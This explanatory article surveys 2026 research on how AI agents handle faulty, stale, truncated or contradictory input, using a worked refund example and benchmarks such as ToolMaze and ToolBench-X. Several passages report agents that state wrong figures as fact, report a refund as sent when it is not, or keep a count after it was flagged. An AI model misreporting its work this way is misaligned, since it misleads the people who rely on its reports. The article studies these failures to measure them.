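# What evidence shows that an AI agent handles garbage input safely

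## How bad input reaches an agent and what it can cause

An AI agent is a language model that, in the programmer Simon Willison's words, "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". It chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until it stops. A tool is any function the model can request, such as a database lookup, a shell command or a payment. Agents now edit code, manage databases and answer customers, and in some of these jobs nobody checks an action before it takes effect.

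Garbage input lacks the form, accuracy, freshness or completeness that an agent's task relies on, and no attacker made it that way. For example, users mistype order numbers, databases return old records, and files arrive with half their contents missing. Text planted to hijack an agent is a different problem with its own methods. People who deploy an agent or are affected by its decisions need evidence that it handles garbage input safely. What counts as good evidence depends on how the input reaches the agent and what the agent can do with it.

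### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Much of the work falls to the harness, the ordinary software around the model. Simplified a little, the loop runs like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call.
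3. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness carries it out.
4. The harness appends the tool's output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user and requests no more tools.

Step 4 matters most here because whatever the tool returns becomes part of the text from which the model picks its next action. Each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and later turns include the earlier history, so a wrong number that enters at the second tool call is still present at the twentieth. When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which could keep the wrong number but drop the details that might have exposed it.

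The loop ends with a message, but the message is often the least important output. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is usually the code it has changed on the user's machine. Similarly, the main output of an agent that moves money is usually the transfers it has made. The environment state is what the files, databases and accounts contain at the end, and the agent's closing message may not match it.

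Bad input can reach an agent from several places, most obviously the user's message. It can also come from tool results, which may not look broken. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a profile tool that should label a viewer of local football videos "local sports". After an update, the tool gives too much weight to one video's mention of blockchain-based fan tokens and returns "blockchain" instead. The label is plausible, its format is correct, and no error appears.

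Files and retrieved documents go out of date. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, yet no single component appears to have failed. The paper also lists stale memory, meaning notes that an agent saved in an earlier session and still relies on, and compressed handoffs, in which one agent passes another a summary that leaves out something the second agent needs. The tool descriptions from step 1 can also change, since some tool servers can change the list of tools they offer mid-conversation.

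All of this reaches the model as content in one prompt. Codex gives each message a role that indicates how much weight its content should have, but the role doesn't show whether an amount in the message is right.

### Fault, error, failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004, defines three terms for describing how systems go wrong. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or presumed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years, and many errors never affect the system's outward behaviour.

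The three form a chain. When one component fails, its failure is an external fault for any component that depends on it, and the chain starts again there. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) apply this to an agent's tool calls in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.) A tool server that returns a wrong result has failed, and that failure is an external fault for the agent.

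Avižienis and colleagues add that an external fault can cause an error only if the receiving system already has a weakness that lets the fault in. They call this weakness a vulnerability and class it as an internal fault. In an agent, the weakness might lie in the model, if it tends to accept figures without checking them, or in a harness that carries out any payment the model requests. So a supplier can look for weaknesses in the agent, even though nobody can promise that an order database will always be right.

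The relevant property is robustness, which IEEE 610.12, a software engineering glossary, has defined since at least 1990 as the degree to which a system still works correctly when its inputs are invalid or its surroundings put it under stress. Ladkin (2020), in *Robustness of software*, emphasizes that this makes robustness a matter of degree, so strictly one can only ask how robust a system is. Ladkin was writing about a court case over Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, in which the Post Office's barrister called the system robust and meant something closer to "works well in the overwhelming majority of cases".

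Ladkin also separates invalid input from mistaken input. Suppose a hospital database accepts body temperatures between 35 and 38 degrees. An entry of 20 is invalid, and software can reject it. If a nurse measures 38 and types 36, the entry is mistaken but valid, so a range check will let it through. The IEEE definition covers only invalid input, but garbage input includes both kinds.

### How an agent differs from an ordinary program

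A conventional program can check the form of its input. For more than fifty years, some programming languages have let the programmer declare that a value must be, for example, a decimal number in a certain range. If the program receives text instead, or a number outside the range, it raises an exception and acts accordingly. Ladkin notes that mature industrial techniques can guarantee that such run-time errors never occur, if developers apply them correctly.

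A language model has no such gate. It accepts any text and produces a continuation. If a price field contains "N/A", half a web page or nothing, the model may ask for clarification, or it may choose a plausible number and continue. Developers can put strict checks in the harness, but the model still has to interpret whatever passes them.

An agent's interpretation of its input can prevent errors as well as cause them. A conventional refund program that receives a well-formed wrong amount will pay it every time, whereas a model has at least a chance of detecting that the amount is odd for the item. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents in live use, describes a case of each kind. In one conversation, a customer wanted a refund for an order cancelled because the courier was late, and the order lookup kept returning an empty order ID. The agent asked the customer to confirm the order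 from a list, without guessing which order it was or claiming to know the state of the refund. It did so partly because its written procedure allowed no other path when the ID was empty. In the other conversation, a customer named one merchant, and the agent looked up and reported on a delivered order from a different merchant, though the records themselves may all have been accurate. The customer then confirmed that order, and the conversation ended in a transfer to a human agent without anyone having checked the order the customer meant.

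### The same input, different runs

An ordinary program that mishandles an input will usually mishandle it again. Agents are less consistent because a language model produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw may stray from the most likely choice. One different word early on can lead to a different tool call and a different result, so two runs on the same input can diverge.

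In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 research questions, ten times each. Ten runs of the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) used simulated tools that always return the same output for the same request, so any variation had to come from the model. Across 1,140 runs, the agents mostly called the same tools in the same order (average similarity 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1) but varied more in the arguments they passed to them (0.69). The differences in arguments had no significant relation to whether the task succeeded, probably because most were trivial, such as "Alice" instead of "alice", but even a small difference could matter where the argument is a sum of money.

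An agent's outcomes can vary between runs of the same task even with the temperature set to zero. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used that setting for every model that allowed it and ran each task five times. Outcomes still varied, which they attributed to causes such as rounding in parallel arithmetic and changing load on the provider's servers. They measured outcome consistency by scoring each task (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the fraction of runs in which the agent succeeds, and averaging the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

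Five failures out of five also give a consistency score of 1, so an agent can be perfectly consistent and wrong. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) also treats consistency and correctness as independent. In Mehta's data, agents took much the same actions from run to run but reached a wrong majority answer on between 5.5 and 10 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't prove that an agent has read its input correctly.

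All three experiments measured repeatability on clean input. Reactions to garbage seem likely to vary at least as much, since an odd value gives the model more than one reasonable way to continue, but the experiments did not test this.

### A refund of 12.50

In an invented example, a customer tells an online shop that order 4417, a phone case, arrived broken, and asks for a refund without mentioning the price. The shop's agent can look up orders and payments, issue refunds, and hand a conversation over to staff. It resembles the simulated agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026), which has to verify the customer, check the refund policy, and then either pay or escalate.

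The customer paid €12.50, but after a software update the order service drops the decimal point and returns 1250. The response is well formed, the currency is right, and there is no error message. The separate payment record still shows €12.50. Many real payment systems would refuse to refund more than the original charge, but the one in this example pays whatever amount the agent passes to it. Here are three ways the run might go.

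| Run | What the agent does after receiving 1250 | Money paid | Message to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Calls the refund tool with 1250 | €1,250 | The refund is on its way |
| Stops | Pays nothing and hands the case to staff | None | The amount needs checking first |
| Checks | Opens the payment record, finds 12.50, calls the refund tool with 12.50 | €12.50 | The refund is on its way |

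The dependability chain fits all three cases. A fault in the updated order service makes that service fail, and its failure is an external fault for the agent. The figure 1250 in the prompt is then an error. If the agent pays, the error leads to a failure that costs the shop €1,237.50. If it checks, the error is still present but doesn't lead to a failure. If it stops, the shop keeps its money and the customer waits, which is a partial loss of service that may or may not be acceptable.

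The paying run and the checking run end with the same message, so someone who read only the customer's side of the conversation could not tell them apart. The check works only because the payment record is independent of the fault. If both lookups drew on the same damaged data, a careful agent would confirm the wrong amount and pay it. In Ladkin's terms, 1250 is a mistaken value, not an invalid one, because a shop that also sells laptops has to accept prices that high.

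The nearest published evidence on how likely an agent is to make the payment is Zhang and colleagues' experiment with e-commerce agents. They planted plausible wrong values at 167 points in nine real workflows and let ten recent models continue from there. The models noticed the problem in roughly 21 to 34 per cent of runs, and their success rate fell to about half of what it was with correct values. The tasks involved work such as product recommendations, not refunds, so the percentages do not carry over directly. Agents also get amounts wrong without bad input. In the simulated customer-service tasks that Rabanser and colleagues ran, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation for every model, so an overpayment alone does not show that garbage input caused it.

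Suppose the shop asks its supplier how the agent copes with garbage input, and the supplier answers, "It is told to handle errors", "It uses a leading model" and "We tested it". All three answers could be true of an agent that pays out €1,250. The instruction about errors proves little, because the order service reported no error. The model's name is also weak evidence about this agent with this refund tool. Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of better models had brought only small gains in reliability, and of the two models that Iannillo and colleagues compared, the larger coped with faulty tools no better than the smaller. How much a passed test proves depends on whether it used a timeout or a missing decimal point, whether it was run once or several hundred times, and whether the testers then checked the agent's message or the shop's bank account.

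## Kinds of garbage input and which ones agents notice

Agents handle some kinds of garbage input far better than others, so evidence of safe handling has to cover each kind the agent is likely to receive.

### Nine kinds of garbage

The table sorts garbage input by what is wrong with it. A fault is *explicit* if there is a clear sign of it, such as an error message, a timeout or data that software can't read. It is *silent* if the input is well formed and raises no error. The last column shows whether the fault in the example is likely to be transient (it occurs once), intermittent (it comes and goes) or permanent (it lasts until someone repairs it).

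| Kind | What is wrong | In the refund case | Explicit or silent | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unparseable | Software cannot read the input in the expected format | The order service returns half a web page | Explicit | Transient |
| Missing | A value or record that the task needs is absent | The price field is empty | Explicit if the tool reports an error, otherwise silent | Permanent |
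| Wrong type or unit | The value has a different data type or unit from the one the agent assumes | The price is 1250 because the service now counts in cents | A wrong type often raises an error, a wrong unit does not | Permanent |
| Well formed but false | The format is right and the value does not match the facts | A lost decimal point turns 12.50 into 1250 | Silent | Permanent |
| Stale | The value was true once and no longer is | The payment record predates a refund that staff made this morning | Silent | Intermittent |
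| Contradictory | Two sources that should agree do not | The order service gives 1250, the payment record 12.50 | Silent, but visible to an agent that reads both | Permanent |
| Truncated | Part of the content is gone and the rest looks complete | The list of past refunds stops at ten, and order 4417 is the eleventh | Silent | Permanent |
| False success | A tool reports an action that did not happen | The refund tool returns "refunded", but no money has moved | Silent | Transient |
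| Faulty request | The request makes no sense, or its premise is missing or false | The customer wants the delivery fee back on an order with free delivery | Silent | Until the customer corrects it |

The kinds overlap. The number 1250 appears in three rows, and from the number alone an agent can't tell whether the service has switched to cents or lost a decimal point. The same fault can also be temporary or lasting, since an empty price field could come from a glitch in one response or from a price missing in the database. Messages from other agents can contain any of these faults.

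A fault's persistence determines whether trying again helps. An order service that times out once will probably answer the next call. The lost decimal point recurs on every call, so a second lookup returns 1250 again and seems to confirm it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested the crudest form of retry, in which the harness sends every call twice and uses the second response. When silent faults affected only the first call, agents completed 60.4 per cent of tasks with this retry, against 47.6 per cent with the paper's own, more elaborate safeguard. When the faults were permanent, agents gave wrong answers in 74.4 per cent of runs, about the same as without any retry. The double calls also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average, which a shop that issues refunds could not accept.

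### Garbage or attack

Garbage differs from an attack only in intent, so the two are hard to tell apart when the garbage contains an instruction. Suppose the shop's agent reads the returns policy from a PDF, and faulty conversion software has mixed in a line from an old note to staff: "refund the whole basket and close the case". The line is garbage because nobody planted it to hijack the agent, but an attacker could have produced an identical file. Since the agent cannot determine intent from the text, it should treat the line as part of a document, not as an order, in both cases.

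The distinction between accidental garbage and deliberate attacks matters more for the evidence than for the agent. A tester can collect damaged documents from the shop's own files, run the agent on them, and reasonably expect next month's damage to look similar, but an attacker will study the defences and rewrite the input until something works. A low failure rate on accidental instructions is therefore evidence of how the agent will handle garbage, but very little evidence of how it will handle attacks. Testers can classify a doubtful case by asking whether the input would change if the shop changed its defences.

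Some published tests fall between accidental and hostile input. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took its kinds of noise from logs of real interactions between users and agents. It then used a language model to write the noise, and adjusted the model's instructions until the noise did as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent while leaving the tasks solvable. An attacker would also search for the most damaging wording, so the benchmark's figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary noise of the same kinds.

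### Explicit and silent faults compared

The most systematic comparison is ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools that Zhu, Ma and colleagues introduced in *When Tools Fail* (June 2026). They ran each task once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault: explicit transient, explicit permanent, silent transient and silent permanent. An explicit fault might be "service temporarily unavailable" if it is transient, or "tool not found" if it is permanent. The silent faults include negative stock counts, weather for the wrong city, and bookings without a confirmation number.

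Each task is a graph in which the nodes are tool calls and the arrows show which output feeds which later call. There are four levels of complexity:

- **C1** is a straight line with no substitute for any tool.
- **C2** has substitutes for a single step.
- **C3** has whole chains of tools that can replace one another.
- **C4** combines several of these patterns in one task.

Zhu and colleagues worked out every valid path before they turned the graph into a user's request, so they knew in each case whether a way round the fault existed. Their main measure, the recovery rate, leaves out runs in which the agent never met the fault:

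recovery rate = runs in which the agent met the fault and recovered ÷ runs in which it met the fault

An agent recovers if it retries a transient fault, takes a valid alternative path, or stops when no path is left. The table gives the average recovery rates of nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
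| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Agents recover less often from silent faults than from explicit ones. The gap is 53.75 percentage points for transient faults and 20.54 points for permanent ones, which average to the benchmark's headline figure of about 37 points. The gap is smaller for permanent faults mainly because agents already did badly on the explicit ones, so recovery had less room to fall.

All these rates come from runs in which the prompt warned the agent that tools might fail or return odd data, and told it to check whether results were coherent and to stop and report any step it could not complete. On silent transient faults, the warning raised Gemini's task success from 6.75 to 43.25 per cent and Claude's from 5.75 to 27.75 per cent, while MiniMax-M2.7 stayed at about 9 per cent. Gemini and Claude completed over 70 per cent of tasks when there were no faults, so the faults greatly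 reduced their success even with the warning.

Permission to stop may account for part of the gain. In the C1 tasks with an explicit permanent fault, stopping is the only correct response, and Gemini's success on them rose from 9 to 60 per cent with the warning.

Larger models recovered from faults only slightly better. Zhu and colleagues fitted a line through the results of six open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.85 points more success on fault-free tasks but only 4.88 points more recovery. These estimates are uncertain because they rest on six models from four developers, which differ in training as well as size. Still, the gap is wide enough that a buyer shouldn't infer fault tolerance from a good score on fault-free tasks.

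ToolMaze probably overstates how well agents notice silent faults. Its instructions for generating these faults require errors that can be detected with common sense or basic logic, without any outside check. A phone case priced at €1,250 might qualify, but one priced at €15.20 instead of €12.50 would not.

Low recovery could mean that agents miss the fault, or that they notice it but can't work around it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, October 2026) measured the two separately, using 24 multi-step tasks and six models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, and similar pairs from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. A language model judged from the agent's next words whether the agent had treated the tool's result as a problem.

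Agents reported a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8 per cent with a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 per cent. But they also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of cases where the call had succeeded, so some of their reports about wrong values may come from general wariness. Detection rates for the three explicit faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) were within one percentage point of each other, although the faults call for quite different responses. This suggests that agents react mostly to the error message. An agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it, so the true rates could be somewhat higher.

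The reasoning versions of the models detected faults at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower than their non-reasoning counterparts, though they changed their next action more often. Kraishan also added a line to the prompt of the two Claude models asking them to check each result, and detection of silent faults went from 60.6 to 59.6 per cent. ToolMaze's warning helped much more, perhaps because it specified what to look for and allowed the agent to stop, or because ToolMaze's faults were easier to spot.

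An agent's behaviour after missing a fault depends on what the tool returned. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) covers 2,100 runs with injected faults on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. When a tool denied permission, the agent admitted failure or gave no result in 78.1 per cent of runs and answered correctly in only 6.6 per cent. When a tool returned truncated data, the agent answered correctly in 39.5 per cent of runs but stated a wrong answer as fact in 38.3 per cent. In one case, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because a truncated read had returned only half the rows.

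Kaynar and colleagues call such answers fabrications, which is a little harsh because the agent correctly added up the rows it received. They also compared different responses from the same tool at the same point in a task. Agents fabricated in 35.2 per cent of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16.0 per cent when it returned an explicit denial, so the fabrication rate depended largely on the content of the response. An instruction never to fabricate can't help an agent that takes its data to be complete. The instruction reduced fabrication overall, but with truncated data the rate went from 38 to 40 per cent.

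### Working out what went wrong

ToolBench-X, also from June 2026, tests whether agents can still reach the right answer when their tools misbehave. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, sort the faults into five hazard types by where they arise:

- **Specification drift:** the tool no longer matches its documentation, for example because a field has a new name or a value has a new unit.
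- **Invocation error:** the agent picks the right tool, but the software in between drops, renames or cuts off part of its request.
- **Execution failure:** a valid request reaches the tool, which then times out or crashes.
- **Output drift:** the right value comes back in an unexpected format.
- **Cross-source conflict:** the answer depends on several sources that are incomplete or disagree.

Each of the 1,106 tasks keeps at least one route to the correct answer, such as a retry, a fallback tool or a cross-check. Yet the best of twelve models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved only 51.3% of them. GPT-5.4 solved 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 41.0%. The average solve rate was 58.1% for output drift, where the right value is still somewhere in the response, and about 26% for invocation errors, where the tool may have received a different request from the one the agent made.

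To find out why agents failed, Tian and colleagues took 200 of the tasks and gave five models another chance after each failure. A hint describing what was wrong with the tools raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points, recovering roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the accuracy lost to the faults. Ten extra rounds of interaction without a hint added only 3.5 to 11.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an accuracy of 0.775 with the hint and 0.535 with the extra rounds. The models could often work around a fault once they knew what it was, so most of the failures came from not identifying it. Hints are not a practical remedy, because an operator who knew about a fault in advance would repair it.

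ToolBench-X gives credit only for the right answer, so an agent that stops and reports a problem scores the same as one that invents a number. That makes sense for solvable tasks, but the first failure could keep a customer waiting while the second could lose €1,237.50. When Tian and colleagues sorted the failed runs by behaviour, 48.6 per cent kept calling tools without recovering, and 26.7 per cent stopped early or gave an invalid answer. A score of 0.513 is therefore evidence of how often an agent succeeds, but only weak evidence of how much harm it does when it fails.

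### Bad requests from users

AgentNoiseBench compares noise from users with noise from tools. User noise includes ambiguous or contradictory instructions, irrelevant detail and changes of subject. Tool noise includes failed calls, incomplete responses and false or misleading content. Across 24 models, noise reduced accuracy by 20.8 per cent on average.

Tool noise usually did more damage than user noise. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 without noise, 0.72 with user noise and 0.61 with tool noise. On VitaBench, another set of interactive tasks, it scored 0.53 without noise and 0.45 with either kind, and most other models also showed little difference between the two kinds. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can repair a clumsy request from general knowledge but can't guess what a database contains. This fits their finding that, among the kinds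 of user noise, contradictory instructions did the most damage while ambiguous ones did limited damage.

Failed calls, which are explicit faults, were the most damaging kind of tool noise in AgentNoiseBench. This seems to conflict with ToolMaze because the two benchmarks score agents differently. An agent with no data can't finish its task, so it loses marks in AgentNoiseBench, whereas ToolMaze gives credit for stopping when no alternative exists.

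Some requests cannot be repaired because they have no right answer. Researchers test these mainly with single questions and check whether the model abstains, meaning it declines to answer or challenges the question. The main benchmark is AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025). *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 prompts from it, of which 3,678 were unanswerable. The rest were included to catch models that decline everything. Some unanswerable prompts leave out necessary context or contain a false premise, such as a request to refund a delivery fee when delivery was free. Others are ambiguous, subjective or out of date, or ask for something that nobody knows.

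A model's reply counts as abstaining if it points out a false premise in the question, even if it then answers a corrected question. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?"

Models often answer when they should abstain. According to earlier work summarized in *PhantomBench* (2026), training models to be helpful makes them refuse less often, even when inputs are unanswerable, and the problem persists across model sizes and families. *PhantomBench* also cites AbstentionBench's finding that training models to reason makes them worse at abstaining. Consistent with this, Kraishan's reasoning models noticed fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts. But the effect may depend on the training method, since rewarding shorter, more efficient reasoning improved abstention.

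A test of missing premises needs answerable and unanswerable questions that match closely, so that a model can't respond to differences in topic or style instead. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes each unanswerable puzzle by deleting one necessary example from a solvable one, leaving the two otherwise identical. The shop could do the same by removing the order number from refund requests that its agent handles well.

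A common safeguard is to measure the model's confidence and withhold answers that fall below some threshold. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that confidence ranks correct answers above the rest but barely separates wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. The refund agent therefore couldn't use low confidence to decide whether to look the order up again or explain to the customer that there was no delivery fee.

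It is uncertain how far any of this carries over to agents. An agent can often look up a missing fact or ask the user for it, which a model answering a single question cannot do. An agent can also act on a false premise before anyone reads its reply.

### Why silent faults are hard to detect

A silent fault is hard to detect because nothing in the result marks it as wrong. To catch the lost decimal point, the agent needs a plausibility rule, such as a price range for phone cases, or a second source, such as the payment record. A price range would still miss any wrong price that falls within it.

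Real services regularly produce such faults. Dip and colleagues sent plausible but slightly wrong requests to 15 public research APIs, which let programs query databases of genes, papers and the like. Eleven failed silently in at least one way, by ignoring a filter with the wrong name, dropping a filter value with a typo, or returning fewer records than requested. One count was 691 times too large. *SilentProbe* (2026) calls the ignored filter a "silent drop" and describes a second problem, the "semantic downgrade", in which the caller weakens its own request to fit the options in the documentation. For example, an agent looking for damaged orders might settle for a filter that finds all returned orders, and the service would then correctly answer the wrong request.

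Dip and colleagues then asked agents to count records in a catalogue whose server misapplied filters or capped totals while reporting success. Seven open-weight models gave wrong counts in an average of 74.0 per cent of faulted runs. The November 2026 paper also tested the newest models in any of these experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong in 89.4 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Terra in 62.3 per cent and GPT-5.6 Luna in 59.0 per cent. Sol was the most accurate of the three when the server worked correctly, so greater accuracy on the normal task did not lead to fewer errors when the server was faulty.

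A second model as reviewer didn't help while it saw only the suspicious response. With such a reviewer, the open-weight models still gave wrong answers in 71.7 per cent of runs, and in 70.8 per cent when the harness blocked whatever the reviewer rejected. The missing ingredient was further evidence, which Dip and colleagues obtained by sending the same service extra queries. If *N* is the number of records that match a condition, a correct service must satisfy

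*N*(A and B) + *N*(A and not B) = *N*(A)

Suppose a catalogue holds 120 blue items, 30 of them large. A correct service returns 30 for "blue and large" and 90 for "blue and not large", which add up to the 120 it returns for "blue". A service that ignores the size filter returns 120 for all three queries, so the two smaller groups add up to 240 instead of 120. No single count looks wrong, but comparing all three reveals the error.

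When the reviewer saw the results of these queries, it flagged 82.4 per cent of faulted runs and 13.9 per cent of clean ones. The agent still reported the suspect count in 77.4 per cent of the flagged runs, though many agents lowered their stated confidence or mentioned the warning. Evidence that a fault is noticed is therefore not enough to show that the agent will handle it safely.

The extra queries can also miss errors because they go to the same service. If a search for "art" also matches "artificial", all three counts can be wrong and still add up. A second source, like the refund agent's payment record, helps only if it does not have the same fault.

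## What counts as degrading safely

Agents miss many silent faults and can't work around every fault they notice, so anyone who claims that an agent handles bad input safely has to specify what may happen when it can't do its job properly. An agent *degrades safely* if it loses some of its function because of bad input, the resulting harm stays within a stated bound, and the people affected learn what the agent has not done. The shop with the refund agent might decide that no refund may be more than €5 too high or take longer than a day. If the agent receives the price 1250 for a €12.50 phone case, pays nothing, and tells the customer and the staff that someone must check the amount, it has degraded safely, provided the staff do so within the day.

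An agent can keep running and finish its task without degrading safely. The agent that pays €1,250 doesn't crash, and it completes its task in the sense that it calls the refund tool and reports that the money is on its way.

Recovery goes further than safe degradation because the agent reaches the correct result despite the fault and loses no function. But trying to recover can do damage. If a refund call times out after the money has moved, an agent that tries again pays twice. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) measures the effect of recovery steps by comparing pairs of runs that continue from the same point in a task, where one run takes a step such as querying the environment again and the other continues without it. Recovery steps rescued some runs but harmed others.

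Refusing prevents the harm an action would do, but it may cause problems of its own, and an agent can refuse when nothing is wrong.

The closest established term is *fail-safe*, which Avižienis and colleagues apply to a system whose failures are all minor, to an acceptable extent. A failure is minor if the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude larger. Losing €1,237.50 over a refund worth €12.50 is close to catastrophic, since the loss is 99 times the benefit, although it would hardly ruin the shop. The term covers only the severity of failures, but safe degradation also requires disclosure, which Avižienis and colleagues treat separately when they distinguish signalled from unsignalled failures.

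### The CRASH scale

Software testers had to grade bad outcomes long before AI agents existed. For *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks* (1997), Koopman, Sung and colleagues tested five operating systems by calling common functions with every combination of valid and invalid values from a short list. For the function that reads a file, seven file handles, nine memory buffers and eight lengths gave 504 combinations. They graded the failures on a scale called CRASH, which the Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University later used in tests of 30 systems. The right-hand column below adds a rough equivalent for the refund agent.

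| Class | In an operating system | In a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The failure spreads beyond one program and may bring down the whole system | The agent's repeated calls overload the order service for everyone |
| Restart | One program hangs until someone restarts it | The agent repeats the same lookup until someone stops it |
| Abort | One program ends abnormally | The harness ends the run with an error |
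| Silent | The function reports no error although it should | The agent pays €1,250 and reports success |
| Hindering | The function returns the wrong error code | The lookup timed out, but the agent reports that the order doesn't exist |

The classes are ordered from most to least severe for an ordinary workstation, but Koopman and colleagues stress that the order depends on the use. Designers of fault-tolerant systems may worry most about restart and silent failures, because they rely on a broken part failing quickly and visibly. The products also ranked differently depending on the class of failure. FTX, an operating system for high-availability computers, was the only one of the five without restart failures, but QNX did better on silent failures despite its many aborts. Koopman and colleagues therefore reported a separate count for each class rather than combining them into one weighted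 score.

For the refund agent, much of the order is reversed. An abort costs the shop a few minutes of staff time, while a silent failure can cost it €1,237.50. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (2018), by Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, extended Ballista's methods to robots and found the same problem. One robot compared its current speed with a limit. When the speed reading was "not a number", a special value that software uses for undefined results, the comparison was always false, so the robot never detected that it was going too fast and sped up indefinitely. Checks for crashes and hangs would not have caught this. In one system that had written safety requirements, 64 per cent of the bugs violated those requirements without causing a crash or a hang.

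### An outcome scale for agents

The CRASH scale grades only failures, and it puts all failures that produce no error in a single class. A scale for agents needs to divide these silent failures more finely and also grade how well an agent handles bad input when it succeeds. The following scale runs from best to worst.

| Outcome | In the refund case | Safe degradation? |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered and disclosed | Pays €12.50 and tells staff that the order service returned 1250 | Better, since no function is lost |
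| Recovered silently | Pays €12.50 and mentions nothing | No function is lost, but opinions differ on the silence |
| Stopped and disclosed | Pays nothing and explains why | Yes, if the delay stays within the bound |
| Partial result | Registers the return, leaves the payment to staff and says so | Yes, if the harm stays within the bound |
| Silent wrong result | Pays nothing but tells the customer that the refund is on its way | No |
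| Harmful effect on the outside world | Pays €1,250 | No |

A partial result ranks below a clean stop because half-finished work can leave records that don't match, and a hurried reader may think the result is complete. In other jobs, a partial result could rank higher. For example, a research assistant that reports on nine of ten sources and names the missing one is more useful than one that stops.

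Several borderline cases depend on whether the agent discloses the problem. If the agent doesn't mention what is missing, a partial result becomes a silent wrong result, like the $32,000 revenue total that Kaynar and colleagues' agent computed from half the rows. A run that stalls without anyone being told also counts as a silent wrong result, because the customer still expects the money. A wrong answer is less serious than a harmful effect because someone may correct it before acting on it. If a run fits more than one description, testers should count the worst one. They should determine what happened from the environment state, not from the agent's message.

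### What the Princeton study measured

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to measure these distinctions. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They took 165 questions from GAIA that test web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The agents attempted each task five times. In a separate set of runs, each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault.

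The study's measure of fault robustness is a ratio:

fault robustness = accuracy with faults ÷ accuracy without faults, capped at 1

Its safety measures start from a list of constraints. For τ-bench these require the agent to verify the customer's identity, use correct amounts, make no unauthorized changes and resist pressure to bend the rules. GPT-4o, acting as judge, read the record of each run and looked for violations. Two scores follow:

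compliance = tasks without a violation ÷ all tasks

harm severity = 1 − average weight of the worst violation, taken over tasks with a violation

A violation weighs 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. Higher scores are better on both measures, so a harm severity of 1 would mean no harm. The safety score combines them:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. They left safety out because they consider violations a "tail phenomenon", meaning that the rare extreme cases matter most. An agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent would score well on any average, so they recommend treating safety as a hard constraint instead.

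The safety score has a milder version of the same problem. The product in the formula equals the sum of all the weights divided by the number of tasks, so four minor violations count as much as one severe one. A shop would learn more from a count of violations at each severity, which the study also plots.

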